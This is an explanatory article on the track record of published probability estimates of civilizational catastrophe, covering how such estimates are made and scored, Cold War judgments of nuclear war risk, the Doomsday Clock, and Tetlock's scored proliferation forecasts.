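# The track record of published estimates of civilizational catastrophe

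## How a catastrophe estimate is made and scored

A catastrophe estimate is the published probability that a particular disaster, such as a nuclear war, a deadly pandemic or human extinction, will happen within a particular period. Physicists, intelligence officials, epidemiologists, philosophers and professional forecasters have published them since 1945, using methods that range from detailed models to a moment's thought during an interview.

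People publish catastrophe estimates for different reasons. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) distinguish three kinds: estimates meant as predictions, estimates that only need to rank one danger above another, and figures chosen because enough people will accept them for joint work to go ahead. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British Treasury includes a figure of 10% for the chance of human extinction by the end of the century. Stern needed a number to set a discount rate (the rate at which economists mark down future benefits) and, on Rowe and Beard's reading, chose one that readers would not find too low. Aird (2020) compiled a database of existential risk estimates and left out Stern's figure because Stern had not meant it as an estimate.

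### Event, severity and window

Anyone who publishes an estimate has to specify what the event is, how bad it must be to count, and the period in which it must happen, called the estimate's window. Severity causes the most confusion. In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave two figures for nuclear war in the next 100 years, 5% and 0.005%. The 5% is for a war that could set off a chain of events ending in the collapse of civilization. The 0.005%, a thousand times smaller, is for a collapse without recovery or the end of all human life.

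"Global catastrophe" has no agreed threshold either. *Extinction of the human species* cites one definition that starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another that starts at a tenth of the world's population. The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise held in 2022, also chose a tenth, which is more than 800 million people, but required the deaths to fall within five years, as Ezra Karger explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a much lower threshold in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, starting at, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 272 AI experts they surveyed about harms over five years gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome.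 Because of the lower threshold, this result is less alarming than it sounds next to the tournament's forecasts.

*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the idea of an existential catastrophe to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 included both the annihilation of intelligent life from Earth and any permanent, drastic loss of its potential. A species that survived forever in conditions it could never improve would therefore have suffered an existential catastrophe. For this reason, Greaves rejects extinction alone as a definition in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Estimates depend heavily on which event is being forecast. The median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

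Differences in the window are easier to repair, because arithmetic can do part of the work. Let h be the annual rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and of getting through T years (1 − h)^T, so the cumulative probability of at least one event is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

A constant risk of 1% a year compounds to 63.4% over a century, whereas adding the yearly risks would give 100%. Addition is nearly accurate for small rates, giving 10% over a century at 0.1% a year when the compounded figure is 9.5%. If P is the cumulative probability over T years, the annual rate is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* uses this formula with T = 78 to convert the tournament's forecasts for 2023 to 2100 into annual rates.

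Aird made the same conversion for four well-known estimates: one each by the philosophers Toby Ord and John Leslie and the astronomer Martin Rees, and the median from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford.

| Estimate | Event | Window | Published figure | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | About 1 in 6 | 0.19% | 17% |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 19% | 0.23% | 20% |
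| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilization | To 2100 | 50% | 0.71% | 51% |
| Leslie, 1996 | Human extinction | Five centuries | At least 30% | 0.07% | 7% |

Leslie's 30% is almost double Ord's figure, but over equal time windows it is less than half. The conversion doesn't adjust for the differences listed in the "Event" column, and it assumes a constant rate, which few of these writers believed in. Uncertainty about the rate also affects the result. Someone who thinks the annual rate is either zero or 2%, with even odds, has an average rate of 1%. A constant 1% rate would give a 63% chance over the century, but this person's chance is 43%, because they put half their probability on the event never happening.

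### Where the numbers come from

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) published the fullest survey of methods, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Of the 66 sources they counted, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. That 45% included every source on artificial intelligence.

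The simplest method is individual judgment, in which an informed person gives a figure, as Rees did. Beard and colleagues do not object to the use of opinion, but they point out that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, and that few people who publish catastrophe estimates report having had any.

A survey pools many such judgments, usually by taking the median. Individual errors cancel out only if respondents judge independently, which is hard to ensure among people who attend the same conferences and read each other's work. Aird raises the same concern about the estimates in the database. Its companion essay, *Database of existential risk estimates*, adds that people who study extinction for a living may be more pessimistic than most to begin with. Multiplying medians can also mislead. A group's median chance that superintelligence arrives, multiplied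 by its median chance that superintelligence would then kill everyone, can differ widely from the group's median chance of extinction by that route.

Expert elicitation is more structured than an ordinary survey and tries to improve the judgments before anyone averages them. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and answer again; Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts argue openly and then submit final figures in private. Beard and colleagues wanted far more structured elicitation, especially for AI, where loose surveys dominated. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has since used IDEA to estimate how much a language model of a given ability would raise the probability of each step in a scenario of harm. Structured estimates are still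 beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages are not calibrated frequencies.

If a hazard has a historical record, an analyst can extrapolate from it. Ten influenza pandemics in about 250 years give a base rate of 4% a year. For events larger than any on record, the analyst assumes that severity follows some mathematical distribution, fits it to the smaller events and uses it to estimate the probability of larger ones. Beard and colleagues illustrate how a short record can mislead. They imagine a 100-year record of strikes by asteroids of a certain size, where the probability of a strike is 0.004 a year. By the compounding formula, there is a 67% chance that the record contains no strikes, and an analyst who relied on it alone would set the risk too low. Counting near misses, here asteroids that passed close by, helps, but it cannot fully correct for the fact that no one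 survives to record an extinction.

For events without precedent, an analyst can multiply along a chain of conditional probabilities. The cryptographer Martin Hellman did so in 2008 for a nuclear war growing out of a crisis like that over Cuba in 1962. Rowe and Beard set out the steps:

- three possible initiating events in 50 years, or 0.06 a year;
- a chance of 1 in 3 that such an event becomes a full crisis;
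- a chance of 0.1 to 0.5 that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon;
- a chance of 0.1 to 0.5 that this use leads to full-scale war.

The product runs from 0.02% to 0.5% a year. The first half of the chain uses historical counts, and the second half uses personal judgments, including some by participants in the Cuban crisis. A chain's main merit is that it makes assumptions visible, but people who use the same chain can still disagree. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza starts a pandemic. Both multiply the chance of infection in a worker by the chance of onward spread, yet the results differ by more than seven orders of magnitude.

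A fault tree extends the chain into a branching diagram. The analyst starts from the failure at the top and works back to the events that could cause it. Where several independent events must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities; where any one would be enough, the analyst adds them, provided they are small. Anthony Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and reached a 90% interval of 0.001% to 7% a year. If the annual probability stayed constant for a century, those bounds would become 0.1% and 99.9%. Rowe and Beard argue that so wide a range is a reason to give the danger more attention, but officials are apt to read it as ignorance and move on. A Bayesian network is more flexible than a fault tree because it can represent causes that depend on one another. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds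 few methods for assigning probabilities to AI scenarios, which are themselves in dispute.

Organizers of forecasting tournaments ask many people the same questions, let them revise their answers, and score their accuracy. Some then give more weight to the forecasters with the best records. Prediction markets do something similar with money or points, since the price of a bet reflects how likely traders think the event is. Neither method can reward a correct forecast of human extinction, because no one would be left to receive the reward. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question on whether humans will be extinct by 2100, and it can only ask users to answer in good faith.

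Purely statistical arguments use no evidence about any hazard. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned that if the present is a random moment in human history, there is a 2.5% chance that it falls in the last 2.5% of that history. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so this gives a 2.5% chance that we have fewer than 5,100 years left, and about a 0.05% chance that we die out in the next hundred. Another version of this "doomsday argument", published in 2016, gives 0.2% a year, or 18% a century. The estimates differ because they treat different things as random (a moment in time, or a place in the sequence of all people ever born) and make different assumptions about the future. Beard and colleagues think such arguments have some use as a starting point to revise in light of evidence.

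They rated each method on a four-point scale. An asterisk marks a rating in which they had less confidence.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely statistical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple chains | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* |
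| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual judgment | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighting forecasters by record | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Every method rates low on at least one criterion, and the most rigorous methods tend to be the hardest to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox accept this trade-off in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), a reply to the risk analyst Seth Baum, but think researchers could easily improve both rigor and ease of use. The ratings are informal opinions about how each method ought to perform, and Beard and colleagues did not derive them by checking estimates against events.

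### Scoring a forecast

Such a check needs a scoring rule and resolved forecasts, meaning those whose window has closed or whose event has happened. The most common rule comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting anything other than their honest opinion. In today's usual form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A forecast of 80% for rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

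Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale. In his worked example, ten real forecasts had an average score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the 80% forecast scores 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it does not. The score grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. In the 2022 tournament, 5 of 157 forecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. They would receive an infinite penalty if they were wrong, but it could not be applied in practice because no one would be alive to score the forecasts.

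Both scores are "proper". *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that this means a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating a true belief. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes q and states p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. The forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel also show that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders. The choice of score matters a lot for rare disasters, because catastrophe estimates often differ by a factor of a hundred and the Brier score barely reflects such a gap. If one forecaster gives 1% and another gives 0.01% for an event that then happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, while their log scores are 4.6 and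 9.2.

### What one quiet decade can show

Suppose that one forecaster gives a 30% chance of some catastrophe in the coming decade, and another gives 1%.

| Outcome | Score | Forecaster at 30% | Forecaster at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Brier | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Nothing happens | Log | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| The event happens | Brier | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| The event happens | Log | 1.20 | 4.61 |

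Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe within a decade, another gives 30%, and no catastrophe occurs. The first gets the better score, but the outcome doesn't refute the second, who gave it a 70% chance. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the outcome favors the first forecaster. It is the probability the first gave to the outcome divided by the probability the second gave to it, here 0.99/0.70, or 1.41. An observer who began with even odds on which figure was right should now put about 59% on the lower one.

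If the event had happened, the ratio would have been 0.30/0.01, or 30 to 1 in favor of the higher figure, and the observer should have moved from 50% to about 97% confidence in that figure. Decades without the event change the observer's confidence much more slowly. If both forecasters repeated their figures every decade, and the decades were independent, it would take nine decades without the event to bring the observer to 95% confidence in the lower figure, which is longer than the nuclear age has lasted so far.

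So a single forecast whose window has closed is weak evidence about who was right, and weaker evidence about calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, which no one can check with one event. Brier had 85 rain forecasts, enough to sort by stated probability and see that it rained only about half the time when forecasters gave a chance of 80% or more. Even with dozens of events, luck can strongly affect which forecaster scores better. A calculation in the discussion of *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* uses events that each have a true chance of 45%, and compares a forecaster who says 45% with one who says 55%. The worse forecaster still has the better score 24% of the time after 51 questions, and 8% of the time after 201.

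Checking low probabilities takes an even longer record. If events a forecaster rates at 1% happen 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that none of a hundred such events will occur. If they happen 2% of the time, twice as often as claimed, there is still a 13% chance that none will.

Researchers will not have a large set of resolved nuclear war forecasts to score. They can test the same forecasters on questions that resolve soon, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell how far skill on those questions carries over to distant and unprecedented events. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose supplementing accuracy with "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. This provides feedback without waiting decades, but a panel whose members all share the same mistake could score very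 well.

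## Cold War judgments of the chance of nuclear war

Warnings of nuclear war were common during the Cold War, but few included a date and hardly any included a numerical probability. Later writers have also altered the best-known warnings by dropping a condition or substituting one event for another, so it helps to check the original sources.

### Two figures for the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of the island on October 22, and six days later the Soviet government promised to withdraw the missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, Kennedy did not say publicly what would happen if Soviet forces challenged the quarantine.

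Kennedy never published an estimate, and his famous odds come from *Kennedy*, a 1965 biography by his special counsel, Theodore Sorensen. It quotes the president's later remark that the chance of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed "somewhere between one out of three and even". James Scouras traced the figure to the biography in *Framing the Questions*, a chapter on whether anyone can assess the risk of nuclear war. Sorensen does not date the remark, and Kennedy did not specify nuclear war. Scouras thinks this omission matters little, because a conventional war between the United States and the Soviet Union, perhaps over Berlin, would probably have turned nuclear.

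McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser during the Cuban missile crisis, gave a far lower figure. In *Danger and Survival* (1988), he put the risk of nuclear war at up to 1 in 100. Scouras classes both figures as subjective judgments made without formal analysis.

Kennedy was estimating the chance of war and Bundy the chance of nuclear war, so both could have been right only if such a war would almost always have stayed conventional. If the chance of war was at least 1 in 3 and the chance of nuclear war at most 1 in 100, the chance of a war going nuclear was no more than 3%. If Scouras's view of escalation is correct, the two men disagreed about the danger itself.

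The peaceful outcome does little to show whether Kennedy's or Bundy's estimate was more accurate. Even if both had been forecasts of the same event, the absence of war would favor Bundy's by a likelihood ratio of only between 1.5 and 2. But neither was a forecast, because both men spoke after the crisis had ended peacefully, Bundy 26 years later.

The Harvard Gazette (2007) reported that American veterans of the crisis learned of a further danger at reunions with their Soviet counterparts after the Cold War. The Soviets had placed nine tactical nuclear missiles in Cuba for use against an invasion, and field commanders had authority to fire them without asking Moscow. Most of Kennedy's advisers had wanted to bomb the missile sites and then invade. If the veterans' account is accurate, that plan carried a risk of nuclear war that Bundy may not have allowed for in his 1988 figure.

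The same article attributes odds of "between one in three and even" to historians judging in hindsight. This is very probably Kennedy's own figure, misattributed. A reader who saw both versions could easily count them as two independent estimates.

### Snow's certainty

Two years before the Cuban missile crisis, C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, made the most confident forecast of the period. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, a Nobel lecture in economics, Thomas Schelling (2005) recalled reading on the front page of the New York Times that Snow considered thermonuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their armaments. Schelling added that nobody appeared to find this extravagant. In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller reports that Snow predicted a less severe event, saying several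 nuclear weapons would certainly go off within ten years.

Snow's own argument is closer to Mueller's version. Snow made it in an address on the moral duties of scientists, excerpted in *State Department, in Statement to FAS, Eases Restrictions on Government Scientists*, an issue of the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter. Snow called it an engineering truth that a dozen or more states could equip themselves with fission and fusion weapons in perhaps six years. It was then a "statistical truth" that if enough states made enough of these weapons, some would blow up, through accident, folly or madness. Because the cause did not matter to the argument, even a single accidental nuclear explosion would have gone a long way toward proving Snow right, but none occurred.

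The nuclear powers did not meet the condition that could have excused Snow's forecast. The 1963 test-ban treaty, which newspapers greeted as a great easing of tension, left underground tests legal, as the historian Paul Boyer points out in *From Activism to Apathy*, and it took no weapons out of service. Both superpowers had more warheads in 1970 than in 1960. The forecast therefore applied for the whole ten years, and it failed. Because it gave a probability of 100%, it receives the worst possible Brier score and an infinite log penalty.

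Snow's prediction failed partly because he overestimated how many states would build a bomb, though he was roughly right about how many could. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) cites estimates that up to 56 states have at some time been capable of starting a weapons program, while only ten ever built weapons. US leaders made the same mistake. In 1963 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told Kennedy to expect at least eight new nuclear powers within ten years, and Kennedy thought there might be 25 nuclear states by the end of the 1970s.

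Snow's claim also has a statistical fault. A constant risk does compound toward certainty, but how long this takes depends on the annual rate. A disarmament statement that The Harvard Crimson printed in 1960 also warned that repeated risks "mount toward certainty". At 1% a year, the cumulative probability takes 459 years to reach 99%. To reach 99% in ten years, the annual rate has to be 37%, and Snow offered no evidence for a rate anywhere near that.

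Snow made another forecast in 1968, this time qualified with "perhaps". Time's *A State of Siege* (1968) reported his view that the world might enter large-scale famine in about ten years, and that the rich countries would be surrounded by "a sea of famine" before 2000 unless they gave aid on an enormous scale.

### The Harvard-MIT panel

In December 1974, five members of the Harvard-MIT Arms Control Seminar spoke to about 80 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Monique Burns's *Professors Predict Strong Likelihood Of a Nuclear War* reports that they said nuclear war was likely within 25 years unless the United States and the Soviet Union abandoned the arms race and promoted non-proliferation worldwide.

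Harvard Magazine published a symposium on the subject the following November. Time reported to a much larger audience the symposium's conclusion that "some nuclear wars" were likely before the end of the century, but its one-line summary left out the condition about the arms race. The participants were Schelling, the biochemist Paul Doty, the physicist Richard Garwin (who in 2007 would give a high estimate of the chance of nuclear terrorism), the chemist George Kistiakowsky and the political scientist George Rathjens. Several of them had advised governments on weapons.

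The panel gave no number, and "some nuclear wars" is a broad event that would include a brief exchange between two newly armed states, far smaller than the thermonuclear war that Schelling remembered from Snow. The panel's reasoning was political. Schelling thought that governments in 1999 would control nuclear weapons no better than those of 1975 controlled cheap handguns, heroin or pornography. Rathjens objected to the example that the American military-industrial complex was setting. Schelling also told the Cambridge audience that the superpowers might need 25 years to lose their "addiction" to nuclear weapons. The forecast covered the same length of time, so Schelling evidently did not expect the escape clause to apply soon.

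Whether the panel's forecast applied by 1999 depends on which half of its condition one considers. Both superpowers already supported non-proliferation on paper, through the treaty of 1968, and nuclear weapons spread slowly. India tested a device in 1974 and did not test again until 1998, when Pakistan followed. South Africa built weapons and then gave them up. But the arms race continued well into the 1980s despite several agreements to limit it. A reasonable date for its end is 1991, when the two governments signed the START treaty and took many weapons off high alert. The forecast therefore fully applied for about 17 of its 25 years.

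Seventeen years without nuclear war is weak evidence against the panel's forecast. If "likely" meant an even chance over 25 years, the annual rate was 2.7%, and the chance of no nuclear war by 1991 was 62%. If it meant a 75% chance, the annual rate was 5.4%, and the chance of no nuclear war by 1991 was 39%. No nuclear war had occurred by 1999 either, but the panel's claim was much weaker than Snow's, so the record counts much less against it.

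### The Doomsday Clock

A few months before the panel met, the editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had moved their Doomsday Clock from twelve to nine minutes before midnight, as Time's *Nearer to Doomsday* reported. The Clock is the best-known indicator of nuclear danger, and people often take it for an estimate.

Scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945. Two years later, the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the Doomsday Clock for the magazine's cover, with its hands at seven minutes to midnight. In 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, the editor moved the hands for the first time, closer to midnight. A Science and Security Board now sets the Clock every year, in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

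| Year | Time to midnight | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet nuclear test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1972 | 12 minutes | First US-Soviet pact limiting nuclear arms |
| 1974 | 9 minutes | Editors less optimistic than in 1972 |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | START treaty; weapons taken off alert |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Annual setting |
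| 2026 | 85 seconds | Nuclear arms race and expiring treaties, climate change, biological threats, AI |

UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports that the latest move was four seconds, which put the Clock the closest to midnight it has ever been. The Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026) says the Bulletin has counted in seconds only in the past few years.

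None of these settings is a probability, because the Clock has no stated event or time period. Scouras adds that nobody has defined its scale, so ten minutes to midnight may or may not mean half the danger of five. The people who set it may also want to promote arms control or draw attention to the magazine, and they publish only brief reasons for a change. The Bulletin's former executive director, Kennette Benedict, openly described the Clock as a metaphor and a reminder of perils that people must address.

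The Doomsday Clock's settings also do not form a consistent series. Since 2007 the Bulletin has considered climate change and developments in the life sciences as well as nuclear weapons, and the 2026 statement also covers AI and the rise of autocracy. The move from two minutes to midnight in 1953 to 85 seconds in 2026 therefore cannot show that nuclear war has become more likely.

The Clock did not reflect the Cuban missile crisis, because the crisis lasted thirteen days and the editors reset the Clock only every one to seven years during the Cold War. By its settings, 1962 fell in a period of declining danger, and the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 fell in the safest period. Scouras reasonably thinks that the Clock followed the broad trends in the political climate, but short crises may contain much of the total risk. If Kennedy's lower figure was right, those thirteen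 days carried as much risk of nuclear war as 40 years at a steady 1% a year.

### Wrong or lucky

Schelling was one of the five who had thought nuclear war likely by 1999. In 2005 he called sixty years without nuclear war a stunning achievement, "or, if not achievement, what stunning good fortune". People who study the period still disagree about whether it was achievement or luck.

Mueller argues that people have been obsessed with nuclear weapons since Hiroshima and that their worst-case scenarios have consistently failed to come true. Schelling was less sure of Mueller's conclusion, but his lecture gives the best explanation for it, which is that a taboo grew up around the weapons. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained of the taboo and wanted it removed, and that year President Eisenhower approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons as being as available as other munitions.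 Yet the United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, or to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina. The Soviet Union accepted a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan, and as far as Schelling knew, nobody there even raised the idea of using nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders had also spent heavily on aircraft for conventional bombing in Europe while officially denying that a war there could stay non-nuclear. Schelling took this spending as a sign that they shared the taboo.

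If Schelling is right, Snow misjudged the annual risk and was also wrong to compound it as if it were constant. In Schelling's account, the taboo grew stronger with each year of non-use, so the annual chance of deliberate use should have fallen over time. By 1964, President Johnson could speak of "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use as something a leader would have to throw away. However, Schelling did not think the taboo was bound to last, and he admitted that he did not know whether it would have recovered if Truman or Nixon had broken it.

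Others, by contrast, point to how close some incidents came to nuclear war. Beard and Bronson write that humanity was "lucky to survive thus far", though they also credit the scientists and campaigners who worked to reduce the danger. Scouras argues that false alarms, accidents and misunderstandings were more likely than a deliberate decision to lead to nuclear use during the Cold War.

The most striking case became widely known only in 2002. On October 27, during the Cuban crisis, American ships were dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, the B-59, to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear-armed torpedo. Soviet procedure required three senior officers to agree to a launch, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface and wait for orders from Moscow. Scouras qualifies the order with "reportedly," and some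 caution is warranted because the main source is a Russian book published forty years after the event. On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane was shot down over Cuba, another strayed over the Soviet Union, and Cuban gunners began firing at low-flying reconnaissance aircraft.

The two sides are largely discussing different dangers. Schelling's evidence concerns leaders who considered using nuclear weapons and decided against it, and we can infer little from it about a submarine captain under attack and out of contact with Moscow. The B-59 incident does not refute the idea of a taboo, and may even support it, because Arkhipov refused. People who trust the system can cite the three-officer rule as a safeguard that worked, while those who don't can argue that avoiding war depended on one man's temperament.

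The most useful evidence would be an estimate of how likely each near miss was to end in a nuclear explosion. The outcome alone is not enough to estimate this. If the Cold War contained ten serious incidents, each with a 1% chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance of getting through all ten was 90%. With a 10% chance each, it was still 35%. Historians would have to find out how many independent safeguards remained when each incident stopped. If the records mostly describe false alarms that operators caught early, with several safeguards left, the pessimists overrated the danger. Many cases like that of the B-59 submarine, in which only one person's refusal remained, would suggest that luck prevented nuclear use. The known incidents are a poor sample, because governments choose what to release and dramatic incidents attract the most attention. The B-59 story took four decades to come out,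 and other incidents may still be undisclosed.

The absence of smaller nuclear disasters is also evidence that the safeguards were sound. An accidental nuclear explosion or an unauthorized launch needs fewer things to go wrong than a full-scale war does, so one would expect at least one of these to have happened if weapons had repeatedly come within one decision of being used. Neither has. The objection that nobody would be alive to record a failure doesn't apply here, because most of the world would have survived an event of that size.

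The absence of nuclear war so far is strong evidence against only the highest estimates. At 5% a year, the chance of eighty years without nuclear war would be under 2%, which more or less rules out a constant rate that high, let alone the 37% a year implied by Snow's deadline. The chance is 45% at 1% a year and 92% at 0.1%, so the eighty years favor the lower of these rates by only about 2 to 1, even though they differ tenfold. Since 2008 analysts have tried to narrow the range with models that estimate annual rates from near misses, but, as in Hellman's chain, the chance that a given incident would have led to nuclear war remains a matter of judgment.

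## Expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that were scored in 2022

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of professionals for numerical probabilities that nuclear weapons would spread by specific dates. Hardly anyone had published such forecasts during the Cold War. The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons. The last of the 25-year forecast periods ended in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared the forecasts with what had happened.

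Expectations for such an exercise were low. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for track records of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Many of the old forecasts were too vague to judge, and few came with probabilities or a simple rule to compare them against. A footnote quotes Tetlock's own view from 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky guesses.

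### The forecasters and their questions

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 group were classed as proliferation experts because they said they had spent a good portion of their careers on nuclear weapons, nuclear strategy or proliferation. The 1997 test was stricter, requiring published articles or other analytic work, and eleven people passed. Nine passed the equivalent test for border disputes and secession. The "non-experts" were highly educated generalists, so the study did not measure how the general public would have done.

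In both years the forecasters considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them states, and judged how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions, and one about whether anybody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. A single weapon fired at a military target counted as combat use, but a warning shot did not. Tetlock and colleagues call this event nuclear war, though it could fall far short of a global catastrophe.

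The researchers picked topics on which change is rare but not unheard of, to give long-range forecasters "a sporting chance". They also left out countries with almost no chance of change, such as Iceland, because including them would have made everyone look accurate.

Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Some complained that it was too coarse for unlikely events. Tetlock told them to round down to zero if their probability was closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zeros. Participants worked quickly, at about one country a minute.

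### Who would get the bomb

Three of the candidates became declared nuclear powers. India and then Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. The forecasters assessed Pakistan and North Korea in both 1988 and 1997 but India only in 1988, so these three events account for five positive outcomes among the 42 questions with a 25-year window, a base rate of 12%. Borders changed more often, in 9 of 40 cases.

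The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better, beside the score of someone who always forecast no change.

| Topic | Window | Base rate | Always "no change" | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation | 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation | 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
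| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years the proliferation experts also did better than someone who gave every candidate the true base rate of 12%, which nobody could have known in advance and which would have scored 0.10. Their reply to three commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), shows where the lead came from. These are the average 25-year forecasts for some of the candidates:

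| Candidate | Declared and tested | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Japan | No | 5% | 10% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

Tetlock had suspected that experts would raise false alarms, since a frightening forecast makes their field look important, but they did so less than non-experts. When experts gave a candidate more than a 50% chance, the forecast failed 23% of the time (15 of 66), compared with 45% (37 of 83) for non-experts. The study calls these false-positive rates, although the term usually means the share of non-events that set off an alarm. It also reports that experts put 96% of their forecasts on the right side of 50%, and non-experts 94%. Those figures overstate the skill of both groups, because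 someone who always said no would have been right about 92% of the time.

Both groups overestimated the chance of proliferation over 25 years, the experts by 4 percentage points on average and the non-experts by 6. Their ten-year proliferation forecasts had no clear bias. Both groups underestimated the chance of border changes, by 3 or 4 points over 25 years. So the record doesn't support the general claim that people who think about security exaggerate dangers.

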